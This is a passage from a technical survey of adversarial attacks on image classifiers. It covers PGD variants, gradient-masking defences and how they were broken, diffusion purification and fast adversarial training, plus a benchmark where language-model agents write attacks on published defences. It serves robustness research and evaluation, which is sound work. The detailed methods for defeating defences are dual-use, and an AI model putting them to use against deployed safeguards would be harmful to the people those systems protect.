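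Gowal and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment a million times with random linear classifiers, three classes and two restarts. When a successful attack existed, ordinary PGD found one 96.16% of the time, but this fell to 92.39% when only one wrong class could be reached. They also proved that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack on a linear model if it has one run per wrong class and the set of permitted changes is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

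On real networks, MultiTargeted's advantage over ordinary PGD depended on which network was attacked. With equal computation, MultiTargeted alone reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network to 44.05%, while PGD reduced it to 44.51%. PGD was stronger on the MNIST network, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the two networks. The CIFAR-10 network behaves almost linearly near an image, but the MNIST network does not, so trying more starting points helps more on MNIST than changing the loss. In support of this explanation, they found that MultiTargeted did better than PGD on a smaller, more nearly linear MNIST network.

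The PGD result of 88.21%, which took 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps each, would have ranked first at the time, but the leaderboard lists only the same team's 88.36% entry. Tuning the attack lowered accuracy from 89.62% to 89.03% even with the same 100 steps and 50 restarts as the organisers' original entry. Some of the apparent progress on the leaderboard could therefore have come from careful settings and more computation rather than new kinds of attack.

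#### Random squares instead of gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a random search that uses only the scores the network assigns to each class, without gradients. It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each set to +ε or −ε, the limits of the perturbation budget. At every step it picks a square at a random position and sets the change in that square to +ε or −ε, with one sign for each colour channel. If this lowers the correct class's score relative to that of the strongest wrong class, the attack keeps the new square, and otherwise it discards it. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule as the search proceeds.

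This attack reduced accuracy on the MNIST network to 88.25%, slightly lower than the gradient-based attacks then on the leaderboard. Misleading gradients cannot affect it because it never computes gradients. Its agreement with the gradient-based results is therefore better evidence against severe gradient masking, at least for l-infinity changes up to 0.3, than another version of PGD would have been.

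#### Starting points that differ in their outputs

PGD normally starts from random points in the permitted box, but two distant points can produce almost the same class scores, so many restarts may explore much the same possibilities. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) instead chooses each starting point by giving every class score a random weight and following the gradient of the weighted sum for a few steps. Each restart uses new weights, so the runs begin with more varied network outputs.

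Any attack that improves an image step by step can use these starting points. With them, PGD left 88.13% accuracy on MNIST. *Diversity can be Transferred* reports that PGD with these starting points also outperformed MultiTargeted against pretrained CIFAR-10 defence models, using one fiftieth of the computation. This reduction matters more to anyone testing many networks than finding another ten errors on one of them.

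### The threshold in the MNIST network

The MNIST network's robustness came partly from thresholding pixel brightness, which suits near-black-and-white images. Mądry and colleagues inspected the network's first layer and found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters scales one pixel, subtracts a constant and outputs zero if the result is negative, without comparing neighbouring pixels. The network therefore worked from three copies of the digit, each with a different brightness threshold.

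With a threshold of 0.4 and a budget of 0.3, the attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the filter still outputs zero. A white pixel can fall from 1 to 0.7, which is still above the threshold. The attacker can therefore weaken the strokes of the digit but cannot remove them or add new ones in the black background. This protection is real, because under this threat model no permitted change to a pure black pixel has any effect.

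With an l2 budget of 4.5, an attacker can instead turn 20 black pixels completely white, enough to draw a new stroke. PGD has trouble finding this change because raising a black pixel slightly does nothing, so its gradient is zero, even though a large increase would cross the threshold and might change the prediction. The threshold protects against small changes to each pixel, and it also masks the gradient needed to find larger ones.

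The decision-based attack that Mądry and colleagues used avoids this problem because it needs only the predicted label. Such an attack can start from a distant image that the network already misclassifies and move towards the original while keeping the wrong label. If the starting image is another digit, some of the important pixels are already above the threshold, so the attack does not have to find them from a zero gradient. Even after 2,000 steps of this attack, the network was more robust to l2 changes than an ordinarily trained one.

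The threshold was also fitted to the training budget of 0.3. The MNIST network's accuracy under l-infinity attacks dropped sharply once the attack budget rose slightly above that value, while the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined more gradually beyond its own training budget. The public and secret MNIST networks both learned threshold filters from different random starting weights, so the filters were not an accident of one training run. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled it on every test image, so the filters alone do not explain the trained network's robustness.

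### Attacks tuned to one network

Attackers who know a network's weights can keep adjusting step sizes, losses and restarts until it makes more errors. This is a sound way to measure that network's robustness, because an adversarial example is valid however many settings failed before it. The result is a less reliable measure of the attack, since the same settings may do badly on another network.

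The loss that gives the strongest attack on the challenge networks may not do so on other networks. On both challenge networks, PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm used in ordinary training, lowered accuracy slightly more than PGD with the CW loss did (to 47.04% against 47.76% on CIFAR-10). *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares the same two losses on later networks, including some for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. On one of these, cross-entropy left 32.90% accuracy and CW left 28.10%. A researcher who had chosen cross-entropy because of the challenge results would have overstated that network's robust accuracy by at least 4.8 points.

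Changing the loss during a run makes an attack less dependent on the choice of loss. On one CIFAR-10 network in the same comparison, the best single loss left 46.62% accuracy, while an attack that switched between three losses left 44.50%. Switching helped less on some other networks, but the results still support the paper's conclusion that no single loss is reliable enough.

An attack that works well on only some networks can also rank defences incorrectly. Gowal and colleagues attacked two ImageNet networks, one of which had extra layers intended to remove noise from its internal values. The network with the extra layers looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

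### Contests with more than one target

Attackers had less opportunity to tune their attacks in the challenge's black-box phase because the weights were secret. They could still tune them against practice networks trained in the same way, and the emailed predictions gave them feedback. Once the weights were public, nothing discouraged attackers from designing an attack for a single network.

Other contests used many networks. In a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference, participants submitted attacks and defences that ran against each other. Attackers could neither inspect nor query the competing defences, so they had to produce images that would fool many unfamiliar models. This discouraged tuning to one network, but it mainly rewarded attacks that transferred between models. A defence could do well in the competition and still fail against an attacker who had its weights.

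The organisers of a contest at the same conference a year later wanted attacks that adapted to each defence. Their proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), aimed for more robust models and more widely applicable attacks. Their later report, also called *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, compares robustness with cryptography, where a system must withstand attacks designed specifically against it. They therefore made the contest a two-player game in which attackers could query individual models and both sides could respond to each other's progress.

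The rules in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* allowed an attack to query a model up to 1,000 times per image. Models had to return the same output whenever they received the same image, and could not keep a record of earlier queries. Without these rules, a model could have hindered attacks by returning random outputs or detecting a series of similar images, even if its individual predictions were no more robust.

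According to AIcrowd's *nips 2018 adversarial vision challenge untargeted attack track* (2018), attacks faced the five best models for two weeks, after which the organisers evaluated all current submissions and chose the next five. An attack's score was the median l2 distance between the original images and its adversarial examples. Attackers could tune to the current five models, but a method that worked only on those would lose its advantage when the targets changed. An attack that adapted automatically during the 1,000 queries remained useful because it could do the same on any new model.

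*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, from Google Research, describes a separate contest with no norm budget. Defences had to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any image. A defence lost if it confidently called an image a bird when all the human labellers called it a bicycle, or the reverse. A threshold fitted to a budget of 0.3 would offer little protection under these rules. The rules address defences tuned to one kind of change, but an attacker could still concentrate on a single network.

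A 2021 contest at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, dealt most directly with tuning. Participants developed white-box attack programs, first against 15 known defence models and then against 15 secret ones. The programs could use a secret model's gradients while they ran, but participants could not adjust the settings by hand after seeing the model. Like testing a classifier on images it did not train on, this separates attacks that adapt to a new network from attacks already tuned to a familiar one.

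This is the best of these formats for judging an attack, provided that the secret models differ enough from the known ones. If both groups use similar kinds of adversarial training, an attack can still be tuned to that family of defences and fail on others. The open white-box leaderboard is more useful for estimating the robustness of a particular network, because attackers can keep tuning after a general-purpose attack has stopped finding errors.

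## Published defences that passed PGD tests and were later broken

By early 2018, researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it with PGD or another iterative attack. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to be robust to white-box attackers but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, keeping to each paper's stated threat model. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their published claims held up.

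### Three ways to hide a gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from the design of a defence. They found three kinds, and each needed a different method to overcome it.

Shattered gradients occur when some step in the classifier has no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine methods, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero, although raising it to 0.71 would change the code to 1111111000.

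Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker estimate gradients through a defence step that blocks them. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the defence only cleans up an image, its output is close to its input, so the approximation can pass the image through unchanged.

Suppose a defence rounds a pixel value of 0.52 to the nearest tenth, and the classifier's loss rises with the rounded value. The true gradient is zero, so PGD never moves the pixel. If a smooth stand-in replaces the rounding in the backward pass, the gradient is positive. Under a budget of 0.031, steps of 0.008 take the pixel to 0.528, 0.536 and 0.544, which still round to 0.5. The fourth step reaches the limit of 0.551, which rounds to 0.6, and the loss rises. The stand-in should be used only in the backward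 pass. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in in both passes, and so attacked a smooth imitation of the defence, the attack was far weaker or failed.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they process an image. One of the nine randomly resized each image and randomly padded it with zeros. A perturbation that works for one size and position may fail for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). The defence's designers had attacked a small, fixed set of random patterns, and their attack overfitted to those patterns. They had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". With EOT, accuracy fell to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

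Vanishing and exploding gradients affect defences that run a network many times in a row. Over 100 rounds, a gradient that shrinks by 10% each round falls to less than 0.003% of its original size, and one that grows by 10% each round becomes almost 14,000 times larger. The attacker can avoid differentiating through these repeated runs by searching only among images that they would leave unchanged. BPDA was enough to break PixelDefend, which replaces an image with a more typical one nearby.

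| Defence | Accuracy reported by its authors | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Datasets and budgets differ, so the rows are not comparable. Defense-GAN was only partially broken. It replaces a digit with the closest one that its image generator can produce. The generator can also produce adversarial digits, so a perfect version of the defence would let them through. The actual version reproduces them imperfectly, which disrupts the attack, so Athalye and colleagues succeeded on only 45% of images.

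PGD adversarial training adds no rounding, randomness or loop to the classifier, so an attacker can use its gradients directly. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy below the claimed level, and they noted that Mądry and colleagues had run every test for gradient masking that Athalye's group listed. They cautioned that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and that training on l-infinity examples gives only limited protection against other kinds of change.

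Cascade adversarial training, the second defence to survive, is weak, although the published claim about it was accurate. The paper reported only 16% accuracy under a strong attack at a budget of 0.015, where PGD training keeps more than 70%.

Thermometer encoding also shows how a weak attack can make adversarial training less effective. The 30% in the table is well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues list for PGD training alone. The encoded network was trained against an attack that could not find its worst-case images, so it never learned to classify them.

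### Logit pairing and a ten-step attack

A month after the study of the nine defences appeared, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, extended PGD training to ImageNet and proposed an improvement. Logits are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network that an image and its altered copy have the same label, but not that the two are closer to each other than to other images of the class. Adversarial logit pairing therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

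J + λ · average of D( f(x), f(x′) )

J is the loss for adversarial training on a mixture of clean and altered images, f(x) and f(x′) are the logits for an image and its altered copy, D measures how far apart the two sets of logits are, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Kannan and colleagues tested logit pairing on ImageNet with an l-infinity budget of 16/255 and targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class. Under the strongest white-box attack they tried, logit pairing had 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for their own version of PGD training and 1.5% for the best earlier method. The attacks took no more than 10 steps of up to 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel by at most 20/255. The permitted range is 32/255 wide, so an attack that starts in the wrong direction has little chance of recovering.

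Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, downloaded the ImageNet models released with the adversarial logit pairing code. The supplied test ran PGD for 20 steps, and raising this to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. They then ran their own implementation of standard PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy under targeted attack fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. When any wrong class counted as success, accuracy was 0.1%, about the same as for an ordinarily trained network.

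Plots of the loss around individual images suggested why the short attack had failed. On the logit-paired network, the loss was sometimes lower close to the image and its surface was bumpier, so PGD needed more steps to reach the errors that were still there. The penalty may encourage this because it compares an image with the result of a short attack. A network can reduce the penalty by becoming stable or by making the short attack end at a harmless image.

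Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result, but replied that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. Their paper does report results for an InceptionV3 network, whereas Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network, so the 27.9% and 0.6% figures are for different networks. But the 27.9% figure was measured with attacks of ten steps or fewer, and nobody outside the team could attack the network behind it.

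A second re-test, by Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, was less critical. They found that adversarial logit pairing may help, especially together with adversarial training, but far less than originally claimed. They concluded that two variants proposed in the same paper as adversarial logit pairing, which use only clean images and need less computation, made the attacker's search harder without adding robustness.

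### Thirteen defences with attacks of their own

Researchers responded to the failures of 2018 by testing defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and broke them all with techniques already well known.

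One of the thirteen defences trains several networks together and rewards them for making different predictions, in the hope that a perturbation that fools one will not fool the rest. The original evaluation used CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, and ran PGD and several close relatives for 10 steps, each one tenth of the budget. With these settings, an attack that starts at the original image reaches the edge of the permitted box only if all ten steps go in the same direction, and a single reversed step leaves it at 80% of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues changed the settings one at a time.

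| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps instead of 10 | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A newer attack, B&B, on the remaining images | 0% |

The researchers who proposed the defence could not have used the B&B attack, which came out later, but most of the decline came from PGD settings that they could have changed. They had tried several related attacks, but these did not help because all of them stopped too early.

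Other teams built an adaptive attack but gave it the wrong objective. One defence pairs a classifier with a detector for each class, and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class flags it. The original evaluation used an attack designed to fool the classifier and every detector at once, although only one detector checks each prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead took each wrong class in turn and raised its score and its detector's output together. This lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%.

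Mixup Inference blends the input image with other randomly chosen images and averages the network's predictions for the blends. The original adaptive attack averaged several adversarial examples, each generated without taking the blending into account. PGD with gradients averaged over random blends reduced accuracy from 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the underlying adversarially trained network. Against this attack, Mixup Inference therefore added little to the robustness from adversarial training.

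Adding a new defence to adversarial training sometimes made the model less robust. One team deliberately masked the gradient by setting all but the largest values in each layer to zero, which makes the predictions jump as the image changes. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image and ran PGD for 100 steps. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves on its own. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training had failed to find the damaging images.

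Twelve of the thirteen defence teams replied and confirmed the results, and the other did not respond. Tramèr and colleagues conclude only that the evidence for the underlying ideas was too weak, not that the ideas are worthless. They also warn against reusing their attacks as a standard test, because for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They believe people have to design an adaptive attack by hand for each defence, and that no automated tool can replace them.

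### Checks that expose a failing attack

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers who have finished a defence should then try as hard as possible to break it. Several simple checks can show that an attack is failing for reasons other than the model's robustness.

As PGD takes more steps, accuracy should eventually stop falling. If it is still falling when the attack ends, the attack has not converged, and the reported accuracy depends partly on when the researchers stopped. This check would have shown that the attacks on both the logit-paired models and the ensemble of diverse networks had not converged.

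A larger budget should make attacks more successful, and an unlimited one should make them succeed every time, because the attacker can then replace the image with any other. If accuracy levels off above zero as the budget grows, the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist. One of the thirteen defences reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.5. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image the same mid-grey. A deterministic classifier must give these identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. This shows that the reported figure is wrong, even without a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues later ran a better attack at the much smaller budget of 0.031, and accuracy dropped from the reported 57% to 5%.

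Attacks that don't use gradients should not find errors that PGD misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest testing this by sampling 100,000 or more random points from the permitted region. If some of them fool the classifier where PGD failed, the gradients are leading PGD away from the errors. FGSM doing better than PGD is a similar warning sign, since it suggests that the longer search is stuck at a local maximum.

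The adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under its own paper's white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network. Comparing these two published figures would have exposed the defence's weakness.

The strength of a transfer test depends on the source model. Kannan and colleagues recommend using a network trained against a multi-step attack. They transferred examples from a logit-paired network to the ImageNet defence of Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues and reduced its accuracy to 47.1%, compared with 66.6% under earlier black-box attacks. Any defender can use a public PGD-trained model as the source for such a test.

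Failing any of these checks shows that the attack needs work, but passing them all is much weaker evidence that the attack is adequate. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the warning signs from 2018 as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into a network, and argue that the signs do not cover every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had said much the same when they published the list.

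### Cleaning images with diffusion models

Defences that clean an image before classifying it returned in a much stronger form with diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which first mixes noise into the image:

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

With α = 0.9, the noise at each pixel is typically about ten times as large as a perturbation of 8/255. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise is supposed to mask the perturbation, so that the model rebuilds only the natural image.

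The defence combines randomness with a long loop, two of the obstacles that Athalye and colleagues had described. Computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps also takes a great deal of memory, so many tests relied on approximations, including BPDA with a stand-in that passes the image through unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this stand-in works for JPEG compression and simple filters because they return nearly the same image, but it fails for diffusion models because they visibly restructure even clean images.

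Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA but only 46.84% under an attack with more accurate gradients. The lower figure is in the same range as the accuracy of the PGD-trained network of 2017.

DiffPure had passed the gradient-free check. In the original paper, its accuracy was higher under Square Attack than under the gradient-based attacks, which the authors took as direct evidence that gradient masking did not affect it. But a random search can fail on a noisy defence for reasons unrelated to masking. The result shows only that the available gradients were more useful than no gradients, and better gradients could still lower accuracy much further.

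Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found further errors in the gradient calculations of earlier tests. To save memory, those tests recomputed the denoising steps during the backward pass. In some tests, rounding gave the recomputed steps slightly different times from the original ones. Some defences steer the denoising by repeatedly comparing the result with the input image, and earlier software ignored the part of the gradient that runs through this comparison. Other tests averaged over too few random draws.

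Kassis and colleagues also object to testing each adversarial example with a single random purification. If an image fools the classifier in 30% of purifications, the defence will pass a single test 70% of the time, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of fooling the classifier at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already raised this problem in *DiffHammer* and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to an error. Kassis and colleagues report robust accuracy below 17.19% after correcting both the gradients and the test.

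This figure depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues required errors in all ten of ten attempts, while this rule requires only one. The rule also penalises ordinary mistakes. A defence that misclassifies a clean image in 2% of independent draws has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in ten draws. The rule suits a spam filter that allows repeated attempts. If each image gets only one attempt, the average over many purifications is a better measure.

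Researchers also disagree about why purification resists attacks. Its supporters say that the model moves an altered image back towards natural ones. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purification against attackers who knew the random draws in advance, and found that the models could not really remove adversarial perturbations. The randomness had hidden effective attack directions. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep fresh random draws secret, provided the attacker knows their distribution. The 2024 paper proposes adding adversarial perturbations to the diffusion model's training, which brings purification closer to adversarial training, the method it was meant to replace. Kassis and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that, because the denoiser is itself a neural network, an attacker with an accurate gradient can manipulate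 the denoising as well as the classifier.

Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored some robustness to norm-bounded attacks. Kassis and colleagues then reduced this version's accuracy to about 0% with smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, which a denoiser is less likely to treat as noise. *TARO* (2026) points out that this attack limits how different the image looks and does not keep to a norm budget. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model can be valuable research but does not refute the defence's claim. By that standard, the majority-vote defence keeps part of its claim under norm budgets.

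*TARO*, also a reply from defenders, reports that two standard purifiers scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10 under the smooth attack, while its own method remained substantially more robust. The method also resisted adversarial examples transferred from a standard purifier, but this is an easier test than an attack designed for the method.

Some defenders now publish the checks along with their results. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages. Running the adaptive attack for longer on 20 shop pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the attack had not converged on the second. Raising the perturbation budget to 128/255 on 10 pages reduced their accuracy to 30% and 35%. The larger budget helped the attacker, but the sample was small and about a third of the decisions were still correct, so the check does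 not rule out that a better attack would lower accuracy further.

### Language models as attackers

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models can break defences, which in effect challenges the view that adaptive attacks require a human designer. They began with 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 suitable defences with public code, but could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of work. The final set contains 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defences that Google researchers had rewritten as clear exercises for a self-study course.

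A language-model agent that can write, run and revise code receives the defence's code and 1,000 images. It has to return versions of the images altered by no more than a fixed amount, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

| Language model | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% (18 of 24) | 13% |
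| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% (13 of 24) | 21% (11 of 51) |

The paper is inconsistent about the 13%. The text gives 6 of 51, which is closer to 12%, while a figure caption gives 9 of 51, or 17%. With either count, the older model did better on the exercises and the newer one did better on real code, so success on the exercises did not predict success on research software.

The agent worked in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It then got FGSM working on 13 and PGD on 11. In one failure, the agent replaced a blocked step with a gradient that was the sum of the input pixels. The software accepts this, but BPDA works only if the stand-in resembles the step it replaces.

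Many of the models' failures had little to do with adversarial examples. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an outdated software library, because the models kept calling functions that the library does not contain. Giving the models the published attack on a defence did not significantly improve their results. A successful attack in the benchmark does not settle whether the original defence works, because Carlini, Rando and colleagues simplified some defences and may have chosen poor settings for others.

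Both models in the table date from early 2025 or before, and far more capable ones have followed, so these scores are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026. Even then, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so a defender could afford to run such an agent before publication.

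## One-step adversarial training and its sudden failure against PGD

Seven-step PGD training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training because of its search for adversarial examples. In 2019 and 2020, two groups cut this search to a single gradient step or less. Their methods made robust training practical for researchers with a single machine. They also drew attention to a failure in which a network loses all of its robustness to PGD within one epoch (one pass over the training set).

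### Two uses for one backward pass

A backward pass can give the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image at the same time, at almost no extra cost. PGD training uses one of these gradients in each pass and ignores the other. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use both:

```
δ = 0
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    repeat m times:
        # one forward and one backward pass on x + δ
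        g_w = gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights θ
        g_x = gradient of the loss with respect to the images
        θ = θ - η * g_w
        δ = clip(δ + ε * sign(g_x), -ε, ε)
```

Each pass updates the perturbation only once, so the method trains on each batch m times in a row. To keep the total work constant, it divides the number of epochs by m, so with m = 8, a schedule of 200 epochs becomes 25. As shortcuts, the method uses perturbations that are always one weight update out of date, and it starts each new batch with the perturbations left over from the previous batch, which belonged to different images.

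On CIFAR-10, free training with each batch repeated eight times (m = 8) took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training of the same wide network and 5,418 for 7-step PGD training. Under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts, the free network kept 46.33% accuracy and the PGD-trained one 45.53%. Repeating each batch only twice lowered accuracy to 33.41%. On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues trained a network in two days on four graphics processors and reported 40% accuracy under PGD. Kannan and colleagues had needed 53 processors for their ImageNet training.

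### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because its perturbations did not start at zero. They went back to FGSM and changed the starting point and the step size. With colour values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, their method is:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ = random values between -8 and +8
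    g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
    δ = clip(δ + 10 * sign(g), -8, 8)
    θ = θ - η * gradient of the average L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
```

This needs two forward passes and two backward passes per update, so an epoch takes twice as much computation as in free training, but the network needs far fewer epochs. Wong and colleagues also borrowed two techniques from a contest in fast ordinary training. The learning rate rises and then falls once over the run, and the arithmetic uses fewer digits. They tested every network with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

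| Training on CIFAR-10, with the faster techniques | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

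A shorter run of 15 epochs reached 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes, whereas the original PGD training code needed more than 80 hours on the same hardware. Most of this speedup came from the faster techniques and a smaller network. With both, PGD training also reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so replacing PGD with a single step sped up training by less than a factor of three.

Wong and colleagues say their method is as effective as PGD training, which is true relative to the 45.8% published in 2017. But in their own table, PGD training with the same techniques is 4.6 points better. On ImageNet, they compared fast training with free training instead. At a budget of 2/255, both kept about 43% accuracy under PGD, but fast training took 12 hours and free training took 52.

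Exact verification also gave evidence that the robustness was real. On small MNIST networks with a perturbation budget of 0.1, it proved 96.8% of test images robust after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

### The collapse

Two rows of the table end at 0.00%, like the FGSM-trained network of 2017. The networks in those rows had been moderately robust earlier in training. Wong and colleagues found that the networks' accuracy under PGD dropped to zero over an epoch or two, while the networks remained robust to FGSM. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

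Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so one attack step had been nearly as effective as many. Anyone who tested the model only against the attack used in training would have seen a sudden improvement.

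A short PGD attack on one training batch at the end of each epoch is enough to detect the collapse. Wong and colleagues used this check to stop FGSM training in time, which left the network with 38.86% robust accuracy. But the network had not trained for long enough, and its clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

### A peak between the image and the corner

FGSM finds the worst point in the box if the gradient is the same everywhere inside it. Gradient alignment, the last row of the table, measures how close this is to being true. It is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the box, averaged over many images. A value of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they are nearly at right angles.

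A small example shows what goes wrong when the alignment disappears. Let t be the distance moved along the FGSM direction, from 0 to 8, and suppose that a two-class network has the loss

L(t) = 0.3 + 0.38t − 0.05t²

At the original image, the loss is 0.30 and the correct class has a probability of 74%. The slope is positive, so FGSM jumps to t = 8, where the loss has fallen to 0.14 and the probability has risen to 87%. At t = 4, however, the loss is 1.02 and the network misclassifies the image. PGD with steps of 2 finds this error after two steps. FGSM training never computes the loss at t = 4, so the weight update does nothing to remove the error.

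Collapsed networks behave similarly. Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against them tended to lie between the original values and the edge of the box, whereas those against a robust network lay near the edge. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) ran FGSM with different step sizes on a collapsed network. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although the smaller step should be the weaker attack. They call this "epsilon overfitting".

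Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the problem even in a network with a single layer of four filters, using a budget of 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small pixel noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

### What the random start does

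Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by producing more varied perturbations, since plain FGSM always changes each value by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every perturbation in 10-step PGD training to the corners of the box. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so varied perturbations are unnecessary if the search is good.

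Their own explanation is that the random start makes perturbations shorter. A step of 10 from a random point, clipped to the box, has about the same average Euclidean length as changing every value by 7. The error of a linear estimate grows with the square of the length, so the estimate is more accurate for a shorter step. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7 and no random start reached 45.35% with early stopping, almost the same as the 45.60% for fast training.

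*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the method's success to its ability to recover from a collapse. In its experiment, plain FGSM training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began, and the network regained its robustness several times. The two accounts are compatible, because a shorter step could both delay a collapse and make recovery easier.

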